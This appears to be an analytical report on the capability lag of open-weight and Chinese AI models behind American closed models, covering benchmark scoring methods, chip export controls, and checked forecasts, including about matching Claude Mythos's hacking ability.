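The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found V4 level with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

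### How many test results become one score

A plain average of test scores has two weaknesses: it treats easy and hard questions alike, and it is only fair if every model takes the same tests. CAISI and Epoch AI instead use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates a difficulty for every task and an ability for every model. In CAISI's version:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

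A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer program adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the predicted successes match the real results as closely as possible. A model that scores 60% on hard tasks therefore gets a higher ability than one that scores 60% on easy tasks.

The odds of success are e^(ability − difficulty), so a given lead in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, 400 points means ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of:

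10^((1260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14

If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, and if V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same idea but treats each benchmark as a whole. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

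Epoch AI sets the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150 and re-estimates the other models as new results come in. In its October 2025 list, GPT-5 was four to six points above OpenAI's earlier model o3, depending on the setting. By May 2026, the difference was under three points. So a gap of seven points in one list and eight in the other may not mean that the gap grew.

### From points to months

The simplest way to turn an open model's score into a lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high and count the days between the two releases. Raschka and *How far behind is open-source AI?* both do this. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out, even though open models had taken 16 months to match GPT-4. The two figures are compatible because Llama was better than the original GPT-4, so its lag is measured from a newer closed model.

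The lag also grows from the day an open model is released until a better one comes out, so measuring it on release day gives the lowest figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had been released, and the lag was 93 days.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in a period. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of three months, or about seven ECI points, for January 2023 to October 2025. Because this average covers the whole period, it doesn't show that the lag had fallen to three months by the end. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or eight points, with a 90% range of seven to eleven points.

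The four-month estimate depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the scores. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these samples. When it required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

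CAISI draws a straight line through the successive American record-holders and another through the Chinese ones, and measures the distance between the lines. It scores GPT-5.5 460 points above V4. If V4 equals GPT-5, the American frontier gained those points in eight and a half months, or roughly 54 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 is 28 points, or about half a month of progress. Random error therefore can't explain why one tester finds a gap of two months and another finds eight, and the choice of tests matters much more.

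### Public tests, private tests and different skills

CAISI's results for V4 show where the lag comes from. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three high-school mathematics contests | 96–97 | 92–95 | 96–100 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
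| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead in mathematics and science, but 14 to 17 points behind on the last three tests. The mathematics contests hardly distinguish the models any more, because all of them score above 90%. Developers can't easily train on PortBench, which is CAISI's own unpublished test, or on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are mostly secret.

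A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern on a larger scale. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a score threshold to when an open model passed it, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. The roughly 110 usable crossings gave a recent lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Epoch AI also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones.

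Tuning to public tests is probably a large part of the explanation, but the comparison can't separate it from other causes. Private benchmarks tend to measure different skills, and all three reasoning tests among the 17 were private. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and errors in those companies' set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some material from one private mathematics benchmark, which may have made closed models look better than they were.

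CTF-Archive is public, so secrecy doesn't explain V4's poor hacking score on it either. DeepSeek had not reported a result on that test, and may have paid less attention to hacking. Other specialised tests also give longer lags. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in hacking. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model had matched it on the private benchmark WeirdML.

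A single figure for the lag therefore depends on how much weight the tester gives each skill. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that treating the gap as one distance hides which abilities the open models have. A company may find an open model nearly as good as the best closed one for routine programming, but most of a year behind as an agent working unsupervised.

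### Is CAISI's figure too high?

CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, and V4 took only one test in abstract reasoning and one in hacking. If the weights apply to the nine tests V4 took, the three on which it did worst count for half of its result:

20% (abstract reasoning) + 20% (hacking) + 10% (half of software) = 50%

The three mathematics tests together count for 20%. No weighting is obviously correct, but giving more weight to mathematics and science would have produced a much shorter lag.

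CAISI's July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, whereas V4 had been level with GPT-5. Some of this apparent two-month improvement may come from CAISI's decision to drop ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, from the calculation. GLM-5.2 did better than V4 at hacking, but it scored 42% on PortBench against V4's 44%, and the two were within about two points of each other on every science and mathematics test.

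A single ability score also describes V4 poorly, because V4 beats Opus 4.6 at mathematics but loses to it at hacking. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip export controls, so some readers will suspect CAISI of wanting a particular result.

CAISI tested the models carefully. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. CAISI ran V4 on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that the set-up worked. It used the same basic agent software and limits on text for each model. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which raised scores by 5% to 10%. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is reasonable for difficult, unfamiliar work, but it overstates the lag in skills that open developers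 have concentrated on.

Kimi K3 would have been a good test of the method, but CAISI appears to have published only a hacking assessment of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the two institutes did not convert it into a lag in months.

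Others were less cautious about K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. Two other estimates don't support a gap that small. Raschka's method gives 95 days on the day Moonshot released the weights, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed about six months and expected K3 to do less well in real use than on benchmarks.

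### Models nobody outside has tested

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use or test, but the leading companies also have models that outsiders can't. In an example from Cloutier and colleagues, which assumes that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Open developers also take some time to release a model after training it, but they may take less because they do less safety testing.

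Suppose a closed company holds its model for 114 days and an open developer holds its own for 30. A public lag of 93 days then becomes:

93 + 114 − 30 = 177 days

That is nearly six months between finished models. The 30 days are only an illustration, since open developers rarely say when training ended. Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, as OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. Unreleased models therefore make the true lag longer than the lag between public releases, but they don't necessarily mean the lag has been growing.

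### The gap that was due to close on 3 December

Analyses differ on whether open models are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at its widest, 9.8 months, in December 2024 and much smaller since. The comparison of 17 benchmarks puts it at its smallest in January 2025 and growing since. Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI's trend lines also move apart. The first two results differ partly because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its much stronger reasoning model R1 less than four weeks later, so the trend depends heavily on the starting month.

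In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, published *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). He fitted a straight line to open-weight models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December. He was half joking about the prediction. When he repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests had grown moderately.

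On 3 December Raschka found that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on a newer Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On any index, the lag would be zero only if the open model matched the closed model's score. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The projected date for the lag to reach zero was never very meaningful, because a single release could move it by months. A line from the 9.8-month lag of December 2024 to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2.2-month lag in April 2026 reaches zero in mid-September 2026. If the line instead runs to GLM-5.2's 3.4-month lag in June, it reaches zero in late March 2027. GLM-5.2 was the better model, but it came out at a less favourable point in the closed companies' release schedule.

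Extrapolating the lag in a straight line also means assuming that going from one month behind to none is as easy as going from ten months behind to nine. Followers gain from distilling existing models and from knowing which methods worked, but they have less to copy as they approach the frontier. An open developer could still overtake the leaders, but only with its own research and computing power, and a record of successful copying is weak evidence that it can.

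Cloutier and colleagues divide the record into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, rather than fit a single trend line. In each era, they measure how long open models took to match an early closed leader. They conclude that this time has halved with each era. The last column below shows the catch-up time divided by the average interval between the leading companies' releases, which the paper gives as 213, 120 and 51 days.

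| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months | Frontier releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | 17–20 | 2–3 |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 | about 2 |
| Agentic, from 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | about 3 |
| Agentic, from 2025 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | about 4 |

The first figure is 20 months counted from ChatGPT's release, or 17 months counted from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to programmers. The tests for the agentic era cover long tasks such as programming and online research.

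The halving is less regular than it looks. Mistral AI's Mixtral arguably matched GPT-3.5 in about 12 months, and on Raschka's index the first version of R1 matched o1-preview in 130 days (4.3 months). With those figures, the sequence is 12, 4.3 and 4.8 months. Three eras are also very few for a trend, particularly when the people measuring it chose where each era began.

Open models now catch up in less time, but the number of frontier releases in that time has hardly changed. The leading companies have also sped up and now release a new model about every seven weeks. Each release may be a smaller step than before, so this doesn't prove that the gap in ability has stayed the same. Still, it supports thezvi's remark that K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now".

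Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains the ingredients for another forecast of this kind. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. It put open models 4.4 months behind, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would draw level after:

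(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ÷ (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 11 months

That would be around the summer of 2027. Mozilla says that the gap "resets every release cycle", which is a good reason not to trust the date. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a new open model revives talk of convergence every four to six months. People tend to measure the lag just after such a release, when it is smallest.

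The simplest forecast in June was that the 3.4-month lag would stay the same. It would have been off by only about ten days in December, a smaller error than the straight-line forecast made.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dborin's straight line, June 2026 (he doubted it himself) | The lag reaches zero around 3 December 2026 | 93 days on that date | Judged it too easy |
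| No change from June 2026 (a baseline, not a forecast) | 3.4 months | 3.1 months on a related index | About right |
| Dborin's 18-benchmark average, if it stayed flat | Just under five months | Nobody has published the same average for December | Cannot be scored |
| Cloutier and colleagues' halving, extended to a fourth era | Roughly two and a half months | No fourth era has clearly begun | Cannot be scored |
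| Lambert, April 2026 | Open models will always be catching up | Closed models still led in December, but "always" has no end date | Cannot be scored |
| Mozilla's growth rates, extended from September 2026 | Open models draw level around the summer of 2027 | Not yet due | Cannot be scored |

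## Have chip export controls held Chinese developers back as long as predicted?

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which US export controls have barred from buying America's best AI chips since October 2022. The controls are based on the assumption that a rival with fewer chips will take longer to match each new American model. Supporters and critics of the controls have made predictions with dates about how much longer, and several can now be checked.

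### What the controls restrict

American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and for the best chips the government normally refused one. It also restricts the machines that make such chips, so that Chinese manufacturers can't easily supply what their customers are unable to import. The first version of the rules caught chips that exceeded two limits at once. One limit, set at 4,800, was on arithmetic:

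score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The other limit was 600 gigabytes a second on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters because developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections than the H100 but did arithmetic just as fast.

| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic score | Connection speed | October 2022 rules | October 2023 rules |
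|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Blocked | Blocked |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Allowed | Blocked |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 GB/s | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

The 2023 rules dropped the connection test. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which is weak at training models but runs trained ones well because it reads its memory quickly. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December 2025 said it would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a stronger chip than the H100. Beijing was not keen, and in July 2026 Jordan Schneider, in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, described its attitude as telling Alibaba and ByteDance to make their own chips.

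Until recently the rules covered selling chips but not renting them out, so a Chinese company could train a model on blocked chips in a data centre outside China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that gap with a rule that took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one.

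In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that export controls should slow China down. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important programming tasks, one that costs $10 million 40%, and one that costs $100 million 60%. Better methods make each level cheaper, but he argued that companies spend the savings on stronger models, so those with fewer chips stay behind. He thought the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips needed for AI that outperforms almost everyone at almost everything, not to keep out a few tens of thousands.

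### "Years, not months"

In the June 2023 Foreign Affairs essay *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding tried to persuade American politicians that they could regulate AI without losing the lead. Chinese researchers had told the three writers that China's language models were "at least two or three years behind". The writers concluded that China trailed by "years, not months".

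They had good evidence for their view of Chinese AI in early 2023. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had drawn attention with WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many weights as GPT-3 but was actually several models whose predictions were combined. Baidu launched its competitor to ChatGPT with prerecorded demonstrations. Of the Chinese language models whose hardware they could identify, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones. A lag of two or three years also fits the previous generation of models, since GLM-130B, the first Chinese model in this record to outperform GPT-3, came out 27 months after GPT-3 did.

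It didn't fit the next generation of models. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have never trailed by more than 14 months since 2023, which means one had matched GPT-4 by about May 2024. Toner, Xiao and Ding had seen Chinese developers' reliance on foreign research as a weakness and compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. That reliance is a fair reason to doubt that China would take the lead, and on Epoch AI's index it hasn't, but developers who rely on others' research can still stay close behind for a long time.

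A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the gap to grow. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that open models were good because companies had, until a couple of years earlier, published their methods. Now that they had stopped, he expected "far more divergence" between companies, between countries, and between closed and open models. "By default, I expect American labs to be years ahead", he wrote. He argued that if they protected their secrets, their advantage could be equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much computing power.

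Aschenbrenner also predicted that the labs would not protect their secrets, and that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the same series, he argued that China could then compete by stealing the methods and building power stations faster. The two essays fit almost any outcome, since a large gap could be explained by secrets that held and a small one by leaks. The most testable part is the divergence he expected in the next couple of years, which did not happen. He had named reinforcement learning as one of the likely breakthroughs, and a Chinese company published a model built on it seven months later.

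### DeepSeek's six million dollars

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and released the full version on 5 December. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 was roughly level with o1 on mathematics and science tests.

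People paid at least as much attention to a cost figure. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded R1's reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek later estimated had cost $294,000.

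News that a small Chinese company had matched billion-dollar models for a few million dollars took $600 billion off Nvidia's value on 27 January, as Lovely, in *DeepSeek Made It Even Harder for US AI Companies*, recounts. That compares one company's final run with other companies' entire spending. Comparisons of like with like are much less dramatic:

| Measure | DeepSeek | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
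| Final-run cost | $5.6 million for V3 | "A few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Amodei |
| Training compute | about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 | 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, a speculative figure |
| Chips owned | reportedly 50,000, worth about $1 billion | two to three times as many, by Amodei's guess |

The compute figures are Epoch AI's, and the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little additional compute. Even comparisons between final runs can mislead if they use different prices. Taboga quotes a Stanford estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 30 times V3's cost. At DeepSeek's rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's final run comes to $62 million, or 11 times V3's cost.

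The same confusion led people to dismiss the achievement. Bank of America called the $5.58 million figure "misleading" because it omitted the costs of research, experiments and data (reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). But final-run figures for American models omit these costs too, so the omission doesn't change how cheap V3 was by comparison.

Amodei kept the two kinds of cost apart and argued that V3 was roughly on trend. He thought the cost of a given capability fell about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, which accounted for another factor of two, so an eightfold saving would be normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits what he said about Sonnet's cost. He described V3 as close to American models "7-10 months older". Tim Fist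 estimated in testimony to Congress that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

Amodei exaggerated when he added that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. A billion dollars' worth of chips, spread over four years of use, is $250 million a year before electricity and buildings. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

He also made a prediction about reasoning models that people quote less often. Reinforcement learning was so new, he wrote, that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could therefore build good reasoning models for the moment. This would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. It was a sensible argument, and it explains why R1 came so soon after o1. But Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all released strong reasoning models over the next year and a half. Investors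 made the opposite mistake. Selling Nvidia only made sense if cheaper training meant fewer chips, and Taboga found that demand for them did not fall in the 18 months after R1. (He warns that it was also earnings season, so R1 may not explain the whole drop in prices.)

### Seven months, on average

Epoch AI has the longest consistent measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models. Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

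Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a typical case, scored 145.1 in November 2025, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed nearly seven months earlier, in April. A single model's score can be too imprecise to show how far behind a developer is, though. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with a margin of error from 139.8 to 153.2. The bottom of that range is about R1's level and the top is above GPT-5.2's, so the score is consistent with Qwen3-Max being a year behind the leaders or level with them.

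The average still looked about right in 2026. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, scaling01 fitted a trend line to each country's record-setting models and found China six months behind, with no sign that the lines would cross. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, put the lag at six to eight months.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by contrast, describes a gap that shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington kept tightening the controls. The gap probably did shrink after 2023, but how far depends on the index. The same method that gave scaling01 a gap of six months on Epoch AI's index gave about three months on Artificial Analysis's index. Comparing an early figure from one kind of measure with a recent figure from another overstates how much Chinese developers have caught up.

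### How big is the gap in computing power?

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 that American laboratories had roughly 10 to 100 times as much computing power, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chinese-made chips don't make up the difference. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

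Chinese developers also have chips that these comparisons can leave out. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Amodei had written that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that seems about right so far. Renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. CFR says the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

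Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores gives only about eight months. That is close to the observed seven, but the match may be partly luck. On a speculative estimate, GPT-5 took roughly 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, and the formula predicts a ten-month lag for that ratio. Some companies also waste their advantage. xAI's Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly lower.

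The ratio also depends on whether one compares companies or countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* supposes that China pools nearly all its chips by 2027. The combined project would then have 10% of the world's computing power, while the leading American project would have 15% to 20%. By the formula, the lag would be only about two months. A dozen or so companies now split China's chips, so pooling them could shorten the lag without any more chips.

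Anthropic used the compute gap in a forecast published in May 2026, which gives two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes for smuggling, overseas data centres and chipmaking machines, and stops distillation. American models are then "12-24 months ahead", and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington does not act and China stays a few months behind. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's computing power. Under the formula, that gives a lead of nine months. A 12-month lead would require 26 times China's computing power, and a 24-month lead about 700 times. Stopping distillation and using AI to speed up AI research would both add to the lead, but the upper end of Anthropic's range looks very hard to reach through chips alone.

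ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of "unfounded confidence" and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. That's harsh, since Anthropic does give evidence and calls estimates of the current lead uncertain. But Anthropic also calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says China has stayed close because of talent, loopholes and distillation, a view that seems compatible with a lag of any length.

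Some of the most pessimistic forecasts about Chinese AI come from people who build the country's models. Lin gave a Chinese company a less than 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, and called even 20% "very optimistic" (Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*). Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI, said in early 2026 that the gap may be "actually widening". Many Americans agreed with him until the summer, when his own company's GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 changed their minds. Both men would benefit from more chips, but they also know better than most outsiders what their companies lack.

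| Who and when | Prediction or claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | China is two or three years behind, perhaps more | No gap since 2023 has exceeded 14 months | Judged it too hard |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | China is not about to surge ahead | American models have led throughout | About right |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Far more divergence between countries within a couple of years | The lag was about six months in July 2026 | Judged it too hard |
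| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | American laboratories will be years ahead if they keep their secrets | Nobody outside knows how well they kept them | Cannot be scored |
| Investors, January 2025 (implied by share prices) | Cheap training will reduce demand for AI chips | Demand did not fall in the next 18 months | Judged it too easy |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Several companies can build good reasoning models, but not for long | More companies did so over the next 18 months | Judged it too hard |
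| Astral Codex Ten, November 2025 | Ten times the compute is worth one to two years | Chinese models trail by about seven months despite a gap at least that large | Judged it too hard |
| Average since 2023, carried forward (a baseline, not a forecast) | Seven months | About six months in July 2026 | About right |
| Tang, early 2026 | The gap may be widening | He gave no measure or date | Cannot be scored |
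| Lin, January 2026 | Below 20% that a Chinese company overtakes within three to five years | Not due until 2029 at the earliest | Cannot be scored |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | A lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if Washington tightens controls | Not yet due | Cannot be scored |

### Failed, delayed or holding the line?

The same seven months support three different views of the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding China up, because a shortage of chips forces its engineers to use them more efficiently. Amodei disagreed because he thought DeepSeek had plenty of chips and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations.

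Amodei thought the controls work with a delay. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023, so V3 is weak evidence about the rules that followed. He expected the effect to appear once American companies train on data centres with millions of newer chips. Epoch AI leans weakly towards a third view, that the capability gap has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has.

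| View | Expected lag in late 2027 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The controls failed | Close to zero | scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index |
| They work with a delay | Rising towards a year or more | The new American data centres have no Chinese equivalent |
| They hold the gap constant | Roughly five to eight months | Epoch AI's average since 2023, and its view that the gap is unlikely to narrow much in two or three years |

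The third view has the best record so far, though mostly because little has changed. The new rule on renting may provide a better test. If Chinese companies train their best models in Southeast Asia, losing those chips should increase the lag of the models they release in the second half of 2027. If the lag stays the same, either companies are getting around the rule or rented chips mattered less than US officials believe.

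Even that would not show what the controls have achieved since 2022, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without them. American companies would probably have spent more on chips anyway, since they have more revenue and easier access to capital. Mistral AI, a French company that can buy any chip it can afford, offers a rough comparison. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 that R1 had reached in January. Medium 3 was not a flagship, but a company can clearly trail the Americans even when export controls don't restrict it.

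The closest thing to an estimate comes from combining two guesses. Aschenbrenner thought the controls roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories. If they could otherwise have afforded three times as much, Ho and colleagues' formula gives:

0.168 × ln(3) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.34 years, or four months

By this estimate, China would have trailed by about three months instead of seven without the controls. The tripling is a guess from 2024, before later changes to the rules, and the calculation ignores smuggling, rented chips and anything Chinese engineers learned from having to economise. An effect of a few months is plausible, but the known facts don't support one of several years.

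## Were the 2026 forecasts about matching Claude Mythos right?

Most estimates of China's lag describe AI in general, which makes them hard to check. In 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, several people made more specific estimates of how far behind it China was or when China would match it. By early December there were enough test results to check most of these estimates.

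### What Anthropic withheld, and why

Attacking software takes skill at both finding a weakness, called a vulnerability, and building an exploit, which is a working way to use it. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but didn't put it on sale. Instead, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software.

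*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos to give defenders a head start. AI was improving so quickly that the company expected many other models to gain the same cyber ability eventually. Anthropic set no date for this, and the plan's value depended on how long other models would take to catch up, which nobody knew.

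Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into one score and fitted a trend line to models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five months.

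Some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI traces part of the confusion to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing's members received was much stronger. In May the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version on its two simulated company networks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the attack on one network in six of ten attempts and the attack on the other, which no model had managed before, in three of ten.

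The evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch AI found no public benchmark still hard enough to separate the best models at this task. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked free software project, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

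On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Since then, "matching Mythos" could mean matching either model, and some verdicts on the forecasts depend on which one is meant.

OpenAI caught up quickly. By 23 June it had updated its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). As with GPT-3, a rich rival already doing its own frontier research matched the leading model well before anyone else. The disputed forecasts were about Chinese companies and open-weight models.

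### What people predicted

In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. He was describing the lag at the time, and AISI's later tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of the best open models, suggest that he was about right. Read as a forecast, his statement implies that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. American officials relied on estimates with the same range.

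Tang Jie, the Z.ai co-founder who had said at the start of the year that the gap might be widening, was much more confident in June. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that he told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. But Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that month that China lacked the advanced chips and vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model.

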